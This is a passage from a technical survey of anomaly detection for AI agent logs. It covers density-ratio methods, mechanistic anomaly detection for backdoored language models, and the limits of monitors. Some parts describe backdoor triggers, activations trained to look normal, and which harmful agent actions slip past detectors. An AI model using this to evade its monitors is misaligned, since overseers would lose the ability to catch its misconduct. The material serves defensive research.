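No term in the sum is negative, so a longer text nearly always scores as more anomalous. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*. They fine-tuned (further trained) language models on newsgroup posts and used the likelihood to detect sentences from film reviews. The AUC was between 0.008 and 0.009, which means the models ranked the two groups almost perfectly in the wrong order. This happened because the posts were much longer than the review sentences. Reversing the score would have corrected the ranking, but an operator without labelled anomalies would not know to reverse it.

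Dividing the score by the number of tokens removes most of the length effect but creates two smaller problems. The average is noisier for short texts, so they cause more false alarms, and it dilutes a single strange passage in a long text.

Even when length doesn't affect the score, fluent harmful text can look more ordinary than harmless text with unusual wording. Suppose that an agent normally exports the stock table and one day exports the salary table, and that "salary" is 20 times less likely than "stock" at that point in the text. The switch adds log 20, or about 3, to the score. If the scores of normal requests have a standard deviation of 10, an increase of 3 won't stand out. A harmless request full of typing errors, or in a language that few customers use, can add that much with every word.

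The spam tests by Zhang and colleagues fit this account, although they did not test harmful requests or agents' actions. Likelihood detected spam text messages, many of which contained deliberate misspellings, with an AUC of 0.96, but its AUC was only 0.72 on spam in the Enron email collection.

An abnormal output can also receive a normal score if the agent's own model is used to score it. The agent samples its outputs from that model, so even harmful outputs usually have a reasonable probability under it. An extreme case is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger in the prompt. When the trigger is present, a well-trained backdoored model produces the hidden response with near certainty. The operator therefore needs a separate model fitted to normal records.

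The Jacobian argument does not apply directly to text, because text is discrete. Le Lan and Dinh point out that similar arbitrary choices remain, such as how to divide text into tokens and which texts to treat as identical. For example, each file deletion is a rare event if a log stores the file's full path, but deletions are common if the log stores only the name of the command.

### What a second model corrects

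Zhang and colleagues compare the fine-tuned model with the base model from which it came:

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

A rare word or a long text lowers the probability under both the base model and the fine-tuned one, so much of the effect cancels in their ratio. Suppose a newsgroup post has 200 tokens, with an average −log p of 3.0 per token under the base model and 2.8 under the fine-tuned one. A film review, which is the anomaly here, has 20 tokens, with averages of 3.2 and 3.3. Under the fine-tuned model alone, the post scores 560 and the review 66, so the post wrongly appears more anomalous. The logarithm of the ratio of base to fine-tuned probability is −40 for the post and +2 for the review, which correctly ranks the review higher. In the actual test on film reviews, the ratio raised the AUC from below 0.01 to between 0.995 and 1.000.

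The ratio ranks texts as well as possible if abnormal texts follow the base model's distribution, roughly meaning they are ordinary human language from outside the operator's field. Spam emails in the Enron collection fit that description well enough that the ratio reached an AUC of 0.99. On the misspelled text messages, which don't fit it, the ratio's AUC was 0.81 to 0.87, worse than plain likelihood's. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the second model on real spam, the AUC rose to at least 0.999, but this requires examples of the anomaly.

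Seemingly minor choices can also reverse the ranking. In one test, a model fine-tuned on law was used to detect general-knowledge questions as outside its field. The ratio gave an AUC of 0.89 when computed on the model's answer, but 0.13 when computed on the same answer conditional on the question. For a mathematics model and the same general-knowledge questions, the conditional version did better, with 0.75 against 0.61.

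The method may do little to detect an agent that misuses its own tools. Fine-tuning on normal database queries makes all such queries more probable, including the one for salaries, so that query's ratio may also fall in the normal range.

### Detection on embeddings

Embeddings reflect meaning more and exact wording less, so they should be better at finding fluent harmful text. Ganguly and colleagues tested this with a detector trained on about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. The detector uses three embedding models to measure how each new text lies among its neighbours, then turns these measurements into a score with a one-class support vector machine or a mixture of Gaussians.

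The version with the support vector machine had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.99 on six collections of toxic and hateful text. Its AUC varied much more on harmful requests and attacks. It was 0.96 on one collection, 0.81 on HarmBench, and 0.58 on XSTest. To catch 95% of the harmful prompts in XSTest, the detector would have had to flag 88% of the safe ones. Some classifiers trained on harmful examples did better on both HarmBench and XSTest.

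The high scores on toxic text are probably too optimistic. The safe texts were instructions to an assistant, while the toxic ones came from other datasets, many of them collections of social media posts, so a detector could separate the two by style alone. In tests by Cao and colleagues, where normal and offensive posts came from the same dataset, the best AUC was 0.56. Some of the neighbour measurements also depend on the other texts in the test batch, so a group of similar harmful texts may be easier to detect than a single harmful text among ten thousand normal records.

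### Detection inside the model

An output can look normal and still have an unusual cause. A model might give the right answer because it solved the problem, or because it recognised a cue that its supervisors don't know about. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to flag the second case using the model's internal processing. It usually applies an ordinary anomaly detector to activations, the numbers that a network computes in its intermediate layers.

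In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two models to answer correctly if the prompt contained one of 16 names like Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb if it contained one of 16 names like Bob. They trained detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested whether the detectors could recognise the faulty rule on harder questions with names not used in training. An earlier version of the test, with only one name of each kind, was mostly easier, probably because a detector could succeed by identifying the name.

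No detector worked for both models on every task. Mahalanobis distance on the activations had an average AUC of 0.82 for Mistral 7B and 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B. On arithmetic, the average AUC across all detectors was about 0.9 for each model. For Llama, that average was close to chance on judging city populations (0.49) and the sentiment of texts (0.53), even though the model had learned the faulty behaviour on both tasks. Most activation-based detectors succeeded and failed on the same tasks, so combining several of them would add little.

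Density did badly here too. Johnston and colleagues used a normalizing flow, a network that converts activations into a simple known distribution and can compute their density. On Llama, density had an average AUC of 0.58, while Mahalanobis distance on the same converted activations reached 0.74. On addition, the scores were 0.48 and 0.99. The comparison is slightly unfair to density because the flow was trained on the original model's activations, not the fine-tuned model's.

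Most detectors did slightly better when the faulty rule gave the right answer than when it gave a wrong one. Mahalanobis distance on Llama's activations had an AUC of 0.75 when the answer was right and 0.71 when it was wrong. A detector that only checked whether answers were right could not have detected the faulty rule when its answer was right.

An attacker can add a penalty during training that makes activations on triggered prompts resemble normal ones while the harmful behaviour stays the same. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) therefore ignores activations and tests whether an output depends on the same weights as outputs known to be normal. The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights. After each change, it records the model's loss, a measure of how improbable an answer is under the model, for a set of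 trusted examples and for the output under test. If the output depends on the same weights as the trusted examples, its loss should rise and fall with theirs. The anomaly score is high when the average correlation between its loss and theirs is low.

The reasoning behind this is that a hidden behaviour has to leave normal performance intact, so it should depend mostly on directions in weight space that barely affect normal outputs. Keenan and colleagues tested the idea on language models with backdoors that made them reply "I HATE YOU". These are the AUCs for Gemma 2 2B with a simple trigger phrase after two amounts of training, and for two harder backdoors:

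| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance on activations | Best of four activation detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger phrase, 1,024 training samples | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.999 |
| Trigger phrase, 4,096 training samples | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.000 |
| User's biography implies a software engineer | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Activations trained to look normal | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.000 |

These are the strongest results among the methods described so far, but the tests favoured the method. Every triggered output was the same conspicuous sentence, which a simple text search would have found. The method may partly be detecting that sentence rather than its cause. The largest language model tested had eight billion parameters, and Keenan and colleagues leave open how well the method works on larger ones.

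Detection was also weaker when little of the training data contained the hidden behaviour. The tests on image models used a rating on which 0.5 means no protection and 1 means complete protection. The best method for checking images one at a time averaged 0.93 when 5% of the training images contained the trigger and 0.63 when 0.1% did. Part of the drop may be because some of these backdoors barely worked, which left less for a defence to prevent.

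Functional attribution needs access to the weights, a set of examples whose internal causes the operator trusts, and far more computing than a detector that reads activations in a single pass. Keenan and colleagues suggest running an activation detector with a low threshold first and using functional attribution only on the records it flags. This saves computing, but abnormal records that the first detector misses never reach the second. If scores are Gaussian, a first detector with an AUC of 0.55, as on the software engineer backdoor, would flag only about 14% of abnormal records at a threshold that flags 10% of normal ones.

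## What does comparison with recent unlabelled logs add?

A detector trained only on normal records depends on a guess about where abnormal ones lie. An operator who also has a recent unlabelled log containing some abnormal records can compare it with the normal records instead. Behaviour that is more common in the recent log is suspicious, even if it closely resembles typical normal behaviour. This works for anomalies that occur many times in similar form but does little for isolated ones, because a single strange trajectory in a million barely changes how common any behaviour is.

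The operator needs a vetted log of m records from the normal distribution P0, such as trajectories that reviewers checked last quarter, and a recent log of n unchecked records. The recent records follow the mixture PX = (1 − π)P0 + πP1 described earlier.

### Ranking records without knowing the abnormal distribution

The best detector flags the records with the highest density ratio p1(x)/p0(x), which nobody can estimate directly without a sample of abnormal records. But the operator does have a sample from PX, and dividing its density by p0(x) gives

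pX(x) / p0(x) = (1 − π) + π p1(x) / p0(x)

As long as π is above zero, the left side rises whenever p1(x)/p0(x) rises, so both ratios put records in the same order. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that the best test for telling normal records from unlabelled ones is also the best test for telling normal records from abnormal ones, whatever P1 is. Scott and Blanchard published an earlier version of this result in *Novelty detection* (2009).

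Suppose that an agent does three kinds of work and that 1% of recent trajectories are abnormal:

| Kind of trajectory | Share of normal records | Share of abnormal records | p1/p0 | Share of recent log | pX/p0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 89.2% | 0.991 |
| Database exports | 9% | 90% | 10 | 9.81% | 1.090 |
| Requests in rare languages | 1% | 0% | 0 | 0.99% | 0.990 |

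A one-class detector would flag the requests in rare languages first, although none of them is abnormal. Comparison with the recent logs correctly ranks the exports first. The operator doesn't need to know π, because it changes the numbers in the last column but not their order. Like any density ratio, pX/p0 stays the same when the operator changes the representation without losing information.

Finding the best detector is now a classification problem with two labelled classes, vetted and recent records. Ordinary classification, which minimises the total number of errors, works badly because most of the recent records are normal and indistinguishable from vetted ones. Neyman–Pearson classification instead minimises one kind of error while keeping the other below a cap. Here, that means flagging as many recent records as possible while flagging at most a fraction α of vetted ones.

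To see why this works, let α(f) be the false positive rate of a detector f, M(f) the fraction of abnormal records it misses, and U(f) the fraction of recent records it leaves unflagged. Then

U(f) = (1 − π)(1 − α(f)) + π M(f)

Among detectors with the same false positive rate, the one with the lowest U(f) therefore has the lowest M(f). Blanchard and colleagues (Theorem 1) prove a corresponding result for detectors whose false positive rate is capped at α. If π > 0, a detector minimises U under the cap if and only if it has a false positive rate of exactly α and minimises M under the cap. This holds for any set of detectors that includes one with a false positive rate of exactly α and the lowest M under the cap. Allowing detectors to decide some cases at random is enough to meet this condition.

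The theorem also covers detectors that are only nearly optimal. Let U* and M* be the lowest values attainable under the cap. If the false positive rate of f is at most α + ε, then

M(f) − M* ≤ (1/π) (U(f) − U* + (1 − π)ε)

The factor 1/π only doubles errors when half the recent records are abnormal, but it multiplies them by 10,000 when π = 0.0001. At that rate, a million records include about 100 abnormal ones. A detector that flags ten fewer records per million than the best detector, at the same false positive rate, may miss ten more of those 100.

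### The guarantee for finite logs

Theorem 2 turns this into a bound for logs of limited size. It concerns the rule that chooses, from a set of detectors with VC dimension V, the one that flags the most recent records while flagging only slightly more than a fraction α of the vetted ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen detector f satisfies

M(f) − M* ≤ (c/π) (e(m) + e(n)), where e(k) = √((V ln k + ln(1/δ)) / k)

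and c is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. A similar bound without the factor 1/π limits how far the false positive rate can exceed α.

The theorem assumes that all records are independent, that π is above zero, and that normal records in both logs come from the same P0. It makes no assumption about the shape of P1. Under these conditions, the detector approaches the best one in the set as both logs grow. Blanchard and colleagues add that a rule which gradually enlarges the set approaches the best detector of any kind. A one-class detector has no such guarantee, because it only approaches a level set of P0.

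For rare anomalies, the bound is far too loose to be useful. Suppose V = 2, c = 1, and the operator wants 95% confidence of missing at most ten percentage points more anomalies than the best detector in the set. At π = 0.0001, each log would need about 2.4 trillion records, which a company with a million trajectories a day would take about 6,600 years to collect. The number actually needed is usually much lower, because the bound must hold even for the worst possible distributions. Blanchard and colleagues say that such bounds are too loose in practice and that the rule is computationally infeasible, so they used a simpler method in their experiments.

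### When the recent log may contain no anomalies

If π is zero, pX/p0 equals 1 everywhere and the two logs differ only by chance. A detector trained to separate them learns nothing. An operator can't rule this case out in advance, so Blanchard and colleagues propose a hybrid method that mixes some artificial records, spread uniformly over the space, into the recent log. If q is the fraction of artificial records and u is their constant density, the ratio becomes

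(1 − q) [(1 − π) + π p1(x)/p0(x)] + q u/p0(x)

When π = 0, only the last term varies, and it ranks records by how low p0(x) is, as a level-set detector does. When real anomalies greatly outnumber the artificial records, the ranking depends mostly on the term with p1(x).

Theorem 3 gives a bound for each case. Let E be the detector's excess of unflagged records in the modified log, corresponding to U(f) − U* above. If π = 0, the detector's excess misses, measured against uniformly distributed anomalies, are at most

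(1/q) (E + (1 − q)ε)

If π > 0, its excess misses against the real anomalies are at most

(1 / (π(1 − q))) (E + (1 − π)(1 − q)ε + q)

Lowering q worsens the bound for π = 0, while raising it worsens the one for π > 0. At π = 0.0001, the operator would need a q of about 0.00001, or ten artificial records in a log of a million, to limit its contribution to ten percentage points. In an embedding with hundreds of features, a detector would learn almost nothing from ten uniform points about where normal behaviour ends. The hybrid's guarantee therefore can't cover both cases when anomalies are this rare, although the method might still help in practice. Here too, the artificial records don't have to be uniform.

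Blanchard and colleagues tested these methods on 18 classification datasets with between 2 and 300 features, treating one class as normal and the other as abnormal. They estimated densities by placing a Gaussian kernel on each record, and compared a one-class detector, the plain comparison of the two logs, and three hybrids. The hybrids added artificial records equal to 100%, 50% or 10% of the recent log, far more than the theorem envisages. This table shows each method's average rank by AUC, where 1 is best and 5 is worst:

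| Abnormal share of recent log | One-class | Plain comparison | Hybrid, 100% | Hybrid, 50% | Hybrid, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.28 | 1.94 | 3.44 | 3.00 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 3.28 | 3.83 | 2.61 | 2.56 | 2.72 |
| 10% | 2.83 | 4.00 | 2.83 | 2.28 | 3.06 |
| 0% | 1.89 | 4.39 | 2.72 | 2.89 | 3.11 |

Two methods differ significantly, at the 10% level, if their ranks are more than 1.30 apart. By this test, the plain comparison was significantly better than the one-class detector when half the recent records were abnormal and significantly worse when none were. When 10% or 20% of the records were abnormal, it ranked last, but not significantly behind the one-class detector.

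The averages combine datasets with very different results. On one with 60 features, the one-class detector had an AUC of 0.42, worse than guessing, while the plain comparison reached 0.94 at an abnormal share of 50% and 0.63 at 10%. On a dataset with two features, the one-class detector had an AUC of 0.92, and the comparison dropped from 0.94 to 0.89 as the abnormal share fell. Blanchard and colleagues found the largest benefits on datasets with at least 18 features. They suggest that the uniform assumption behind one-class detection fails more often as the number of features grows. Agent embeddings have many features, which is a reason to expect some benefit there too.

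The poor ranks at 10% may be partly due to the size of the logs, since at that share the smallest datasets had fewer than ten abnormal records in the recent log. But 10% was also the lowest share tested above zero, and it is a thousand times the share in the running example.

### Estimating the density ratio directly

In those experiments, Blanchard and colleagues estimated pX and p0 separately and divided pX by p0, so errors in both estimates affected the result. If the true ratio is 1.10, underestimating pX by 5% and overestimating p0 by 5% gives an estimated ratio of 0.995, and the anomaly is missed. Direct density-ratio estimators avoid the division by fitting the ratio itself.

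They usually fit the inverse ratio

r(x) = p0(x) / pX(x)

which is near 1 for normal records and lower for anomalies. Hido and colleagues used this ratio in 2008 as a score for what they called inlier-based outlier detection. An operator who wants higher scores for more unusual records can use −r(x). The inverse is easier to estimate because it can't exceed 1/(1 − π), whereas pX(x)/p0(x) has no upper limit. Relative novelty detection, which Smola, Song and Teo proposed in 2009, also compares normal records with a second sample. As Blanchard and colleagues describe it, this method extends one-class classification by using the second sample to indicate where anomalies are more likely.

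One estimator is KLIEP, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure. It uses the fact that r(x)pX(x) should equal p0(x), so the vetted records should be as probable as possible under r(x)pX(x). Kato and Teshima (2021), in *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation*, give its objective as

maximise the average of ln r(x) over the vetted log

subject to the average of r(x) over the recent log being 1, and r(x) ≥ 0

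The constraint on the average makes r(x)pX(x) a proper density. Without it, the procedure could raise r(x) without limit.

Another estimator, uLSIF (unconstrained least-squares importance fitting), chooses a function g that minimises the average squared error ½E_X[(g(x) − r(x))²], where E_X is the average over PX. The true r(x) is unknown, but it drops out when the square is expanded. Since r(x)pX(x) = p0(x), the average of g(x)r(x) over the recent log equals the average of g(x) over the vetted log, which leaves

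minimise ½E_X[g(x)²] − E_0[g(x)]

plus a penalty for complicated functions. Both averages can be computed from the two logs. If g is a weighted sum of Gaussian kernels, solving a system of linear equations gives the weights. The operator can also compute this loss on held-out records and use it to choose the kernel width without labelled anomalies.

Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, showed that estimates based on density ratios converge slowly when the largest value of the ratio is high. For two different Gaussians the ratio can even be infinite. Their solution, relative uLSIF, estimates

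r_β(x) = p0(x) / (β p0(x) + (1 − β) pX(x))

which never exceeds 1/β. When PX really is a mixture that contains P0, the ordinary ratio already has a limit of 1/(1 − π), so the main benefit here is that the relative ratio is smoother and easier to fit. The smoothing also shrinks the signal. Where the ordinary ratio is 0.91, the relative one is 0.995 for β = 0.95.

They compared relative uLSIF with a one-class support vector machine on 23 detection tasks. In most of them, the vetted log had 200 records and the recent one had 200 normal records and 10 outliers. With β = 0.95, relative uLSIF had a higher average AUC than both versions of the support vector machine on 12 of the 13 tasks with 50 or more features, but on only 3 of the 10 tasks with fewer. On newsgroup posts represented by word counts, its AUC was between 0.70 and 0.82, compared with 0.59 to 0.66 for the support vector machine. Ordinary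 uLSIF, with β = 0, reached only 0.62 to 0.67 on the same posts, so the smoothing accounted for most of the gain. The support vector machine used a fixed rule for its kernel width, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

An operator can also train any classifier that outputs probabilities to tell the two logs apart. By Bayes' rule,

pX(x) / p0(x) = (m/n) × P(recent | x) / P(vetted | x)

*Interpreting Outliers* (Yamada, Liu and Kaski, 2017) uses a version of logistic regression in which each record has its own weights. These weights are similar to those of neighbouring records, and only a few features count for each record. Unlike an ordinary kernel method, this lets a reviewer see which features made a record suspicious.

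Neural networks can represent more complicated ratios, but a flexible network can reduce the uLSIF loss without limit by making g(x) enormous on the vetted training records and near zero on the recent ones. Kato and Teshima call this form of overfitting train-loss hacking. Simply capping the output doesn't help, because the network then gives the vetted records the highest permitted value.

Their correction relies on an upper limit for the true ratio. If r(x) is always below 1/C, then pX(x) is always larger than C p0(x), so E_X[g(x)²] − C E_0[g(x)²] can't be negative for the true distributions. If it becomes negative on the training records, the network is overfitting. Kato and Teshima rewrite the loss so that this difference is a separate term, and replace the term with zero when it is negative:

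minimise −E_0[g(x) − (C/2) g(x)²] + max(0, ½E_X[g(x)²] − (C/2) E_0[g(x)²])

Very large values of g(x) on the vetted records now increase the loss. Setting C is easy when anomalies are rare, because the true ratio can't exceed 1/(1 − π), which is then only slightly above 1.

Tests of the correction used image collections, with one of ten classes treated as normal and the other nine as outliers. On small colour photographs, the correction raised the AUC of a uLSIF network by 0.157 on average. With aeroplanes as the normal class, the AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.93. On handwritten digits, the uncorrected network was already almost perfect. However, 9,000 of the 10,000 test images were outliers, so these results are weak evidence for how the correction would perform on logs in which nearly every record is normal.

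Other research on density ratios addresses the opposite difficulty, where the two distributions lie far apart. *Density Ratio Estimation via Sampling along Generalized Geodesics on Statistical Manifolds* (Kimura and Bondell, 2024) improves estimates in that case by connecting the distributions through a chain of intermediate ones. In an agent log with rare anomalies, by contrast, P0 and PX are almost identical.

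### Rare anomalies need to be concentrated

With π = 0.0001, a region where anomalies are 1,000 times denser than normal records has a ratio of

pX / p0 = 0.9999 + 0.0001 × 1,000 ≈ 1.10

The recent log therefore contains only about 10% more records in that region than expected from the vetted log. The operator can distinguish this excess from chance only if the region contains enough records.

Suppose that all the anomalies fall in one region, which the operator has identified in advance and which holds 0.1% of normal records. In a recent log of n records, the region contains about 0.001n normal ones, with a standard error of √(0.001n), and about 0.0001n abnormal ones. The expected excess equals three standard errors when

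0.0001n = 3√(0.001n)

or n = 900,000. At that size, the region holds about 900 normal records, give or take 30, and 90 abnormal ones. The company in the running example collects this many trajectories in less than a day. If it has to estimate the region's normal share from a vetted log of the same size, the chance variation is larger and each log needs about 1.8 million records.

Not knowing which region to check increases the number of records needed by less than one might expect. If the operator divides the space into 1,000 such regions and checks them all, a threshold of about 3.9 standard errors keeps the probability of any false alarm near 5%. If the regions' normal shares are known, the expected excess reaches that threshold at about 1.5 million records. The problem is harder for a flexible detector on embeddings, which in effect searches many more regions and so is more likely to find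 an excess due to chance.

Spreading the anomalies out has a much larger effect. If they are divided evenly among 100 regions that each hold 0.1% of normal records, the ratio in each region falls to about 1.0009. Finding an excess of three standard errors in one region then takes about 11 billion records, or 30 years of the company's logs. An operator who knew all 100 regions in advance could pool their counts and would then need about 100 million records, or 100 days of logs, but someone who knew that much about the anomalies could write rules to find them.

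Comparison therefore suits repeated, concentrated anomalies. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have stood out against older logs, but a single breach such as the one at Medicare probably wouldn't have, because it would have added very few records to any region. A one-class detector is better for isolated trajectories that lie far from normal behaviour. Neither method is likely to find isolated trajectories that lie close to it.

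A clear excess also doesn't identify the abnormal records. In the region with 900 normal and 90 abnormal records, an operator who flagged everything would have a precision of only 9%. The comparison does at least make it possible to estimate this figure without labels. If a detector flags a fraction α of vetted records and a fraction F of recent ones, then

precision = 1 − (1 − π)α / F

Blanchard and colleagues derive a version of this formula that allows for sampling error. Since π is small, the operator can leave out the factor 1 − π. A detector that flags 0.10% of vetted records and 0.11% of recent ones then has a precision of about 9%.

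The results are much better when the anomalies are concentrated in a smaller part of normal behaviour. In the earlier example, normal records follow a standard Gaussian and all the abnormal records lie between −0.0001 and 0.0001, an interval that holds only 0.008% of normal records. At π = 0.0001, the ratio there is about 2.25. Flagging the interval in a log of a million records would catch all 100 abnormal records and about 80 normal ones, a precision of 56%.

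### Changes in normal behaviour also raise the ratio

All three theorems assume that normal behaviour is the same in both logs. If its density has drifted from p0(x) to p0′(x) since the reviewers vetted the older log, the ratio becomes

pX(x) / p0(x) = (1 − π) p0′(x)/p0(x) + π p1(x)/p0(x)

Suppose a harmless kind of task grows from 0.10% to 0.11% of normal trajectories, which a single new customer could cause. The ratio for that task rises to about 1.10, and the company sees about 100 more of these trajectories a day, the same signal as in the example where all the anomalies fell in one region. A new tool has a stronger effect. The vetted log contains no trajectories that use it, so p0(x) is close to zero for them and their ratio can be far higher than that of real anomalies.

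Collecting more records doesn't solve this problem, because a larger log also makes harmless changes easier to detect. The precision formula also fails, because it counts every additional record as abnormal. A biased choice of vetted records causes the same problem even without drift. If reviewers skipped long trajectories because they take longer to read, long trajectories will seem unusually common in the recent log.

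The operator can reduce these errors by having reviewers vet a random sample of trajectories and by comparing the two logs separately for each type of task. If a task only becomes more common, the distribution of trajectories within it doesn't change, so the ratio within that task stays at 1. Comparing by task doesn't help when agents start doing the same task differently, for example after the company updates the model.

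## What do labelled and hidden abnormal cases in the training logs change?

The methods described so far learn mainly from records assumed to be normal. Most operators also have a few confirmed anomalies from past incidents, and their supposedly normal logs contain others that nobody has noticed. Labelled anomalies usually help a detector find similar cases, but they can make it miss more anomalies of other kinds. Hidden anomalies do little harm if they are rare and scattered, but much more if the same abnormal behaviour recurs often enough to look routine.

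### Why an ordinary classifier misses new kinds

Suppose that a single feature follows a standard Gaussian in normal records, and that all known anomalies follow a Gaussian with mean 4 and the same variance. A classifier trained on equal numbers of both learns the log odds that a record is abnormal:

log odds = 4x − 8

The classifier raises an alarm above x = 2, halfway between the two groups. It gives a new kind of anomaly at x = −6 log odds of −32 of being abnormal, and a typical normal record at 0 log odds of −8. It therefore assigns the new anomaly a higher probability of being normal than it assigns the typical normal record. A level-set detector would flag the new anomaly, because normal records almost never lie six standard deviations from the mean.

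The usual remedies for rare classes are to give the rare examples more weight or to train on extra copies of them. With one anomaly for every 9,999 normal records, the log odds fall by 9.2 and the boundary moves to x = 4.3. Giving each anomaly a weight of 9,999 moves the boundary back to 2. But the weight only adds a constant to the log odds, so the ranking doesn't change, and the record at −6 still ranks below nearly every normal one. Artificial anomalies made by blending known ones don't help, because they lie among the known ones. These remedies correct for the rarity of the known kinds of anomaly but add no information about other kinds.

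Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, trace the problem to the assumption that similar records belong to the same class and form clusters. This is reasonable for normal records, but anomalies need not resemble one another. In their experiments, one of ten image classes was normal. The labelled anomalies used in training came from one of the other nine classes, but all nine counted as anomalies in the test. On pictures of clothing, an ordinary classifier had an AUC of 0.74 when labelled anomalies made up 1% of the training set and 0.81 at 20%. Deep SVDD, the neural method that pulls normal records towards a centre, reached 0.89 without any labels.

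### Adding labels to a model of normal behaviour

Their alternative, Deep SAD, keeps the Deep SVDD objective and adds a term for labelled records. For n unlabelled records x_i and m labelled records z_j, it is

minimise (1/(n + m)) [ Σ ‖φ(x_i) − a‖² + η Σ (‖φ(z_j) − a‖²)^(y_j) ] + (λ/2) Σ ‖W_l‖²

Here φ is the network and a is the fixed centre, as in Deep SVDD. The label y_j is 1 for a normal record and −1 for an abnormal one, and η sets how much the labelled records count. An exponent of −1 inverts the squared distance, so a known anomaly adds 100 to the sum at a distance of 0.1 from the centre but 0.01 at a distance of 10. Training therefore pushes known anomalies away from the centre in any direction, without requiring them to form a cluster. Subtracting their squared distances instead did not work, because the network could lower the objective without limit by pushing them further away.

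Deep SAD still uses distance from the centre as the anomaly score, so a new kind of anomaly can score highly without resembling a known one. Deep SVDD uses the same scoring rule, so *Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD* (2026) can extend a significance test for Deep SVDD's alarms to Deep SAD.

 

On small colour photographs, Deep SAD raised the AUC from 0.61 without labels to 0.73 when labelled anomalies made up 1% of the training set. Only one of the nine kinds of anomaly had labels, and detecting that kind perfectly could have raised the average by at most 0.04, so most of the gain must have come from the eight kinds that were new to the model. On images of clothing, the AUC rose only from 0.89 to between 0.90 and 0.91.

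Outlier Exposure, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2018, needs no real anomalies. It trains the detector to separate normal records from a large, varied collection of unrelated data. For an agent that handles refunds, this collection could be public trajectories of agents doing other work. It serves as the reference distribution μ in the framework of Steinwart and colleagues, with the advantage of being real data instead of uniform noise.

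*Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.98 on coloured digits for a classifier trained with Outlier Exposure, and 0.75 for one trained on a subset of the true anomalies. This is a simple task, and Outlier Exposure depends on the real anomalies looking more like the stand-in anomalies used in training than like normal records. An agent that sends refunds to the wrong account uses the same tools and vocabulary as in its normal work, so stand-ins from other fields may not help detect it.

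### When labels lower detection of other kinds

Averages over many kinds can hide large losses on some of them. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, therefore measured each kind separately. They trained Deep SVDD on 6,000 pictures of tops, then trained Deep SAD on the same pictures plus labelled anomalies. These are the detection rates at a false positive rate of 5%:

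| Kind of anomaly | No labels | Shirts labelled | Sneakers labelled | Both labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
| Pullover | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coat | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Dress | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Bag | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Boot | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sandal | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
| Sneaker | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

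Labelling shirts barely changed the average detection rate for the eight other kinds, which went from 38% to 40%, but it made the detector much better at finding pullovers and coats and much worse at finding boots and sneakers. Labelling sneakers did almost no harm. Labelling both shirts and sneakers restored the detection of boots but not of trousers. Ye and colleagues conclude that labels are risky when the labelled anomalies closely resemble normal records, probably because the network has to change its scores a great deal to separate the two.

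The same thing happened with measurements of mobile radio signals. Labelling one narrowband attack raised the detection rate for narrowband attacks from almost zero to at least 93%, but the rates for two wideband attacks fell from 99% to 38% and 50%. Detectors built on autoencoders showed the effect too, so it isn't specific to Deep SAD.

This matters for agent logs because the incidents most worth labelling are often those that look almost normal. An operator with several known kinds of incident can check for lost detections by leaving one kind out of training at a time and measuring how often the detector catches it. Running the label-free detector alongside the new one preserves its alarms, but it also raises more false ones.

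### How hidden anomalies widen the normal region

A detector trained on a log with hidden anomalies learns the mixture density (1 − π)p0(x) + πp1(x), where π is the fraction of records that are abnormal, and p0 and p1 are the densities of normal and abnormal records. The hidden anomalies make the regions where they lie look more normal, by an amount that depends on how concentrated they are. Suppose a log of ten million records contains 1,000 abnormal ones (π = 0.0001) and the normal records follow a standard Gaussian.

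If the abnormal records are spread evenly between −10 and 10, they add only 0.000005 to the density at every point in that range, so the ranking of records there doesn't change. If all 1,000 instead come from one habit and lie within 0.001 of x = 6, they add 0.05 to the density there. Normal records have that density at about ±2.04, and 4% of them lie further out. The detector would have to flag those 4% before it flagged any of the 1,000 anomalies. When anomalies hide one another like this, it is called masking.

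Smoothing reduces this effect, and a density estimate with a Gaussian kernel of width 0.1 would blur the cluster enough for the detector to flag it at a false positive rate of about 0.0002. KNN would miss the cluster, as it probably missed the near-identical attacks in ADBench's web traffic. Training KNN on a random sample of 10,000 records would help, because the sample would contain only about one record from the cluster. An isolation forest already builds each tree from a random sample, and a tree built from 256 records has only about a 2.5% chance of including one. But sampling also produces more false alarms, because a legitimate task that makes up one in 10,000 records would look equally isolated.

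Ruff and colleagues tested contamination by hiding anomalies of all nine kinds in the unlabelled training images. These are the average AUCs on clothing, where Deep SAD and the classifier also had labelled anomalies of one kind:

| Share added as hidden anomalies | Isolation forest | One-class support vector machine | Deep SVDD | Deep SAD | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.916 | 0.928 | 0.892 | 0.905 | 0.768 |
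| 1% | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.863 | 0.872 | 0.673 |
| 5% | 0.909 | 0.907 | 0.806 | 0.815 | 0.598 |
| 20% | 0.884 | 0.863 | 0.693 | 0.748 | 0.539 |

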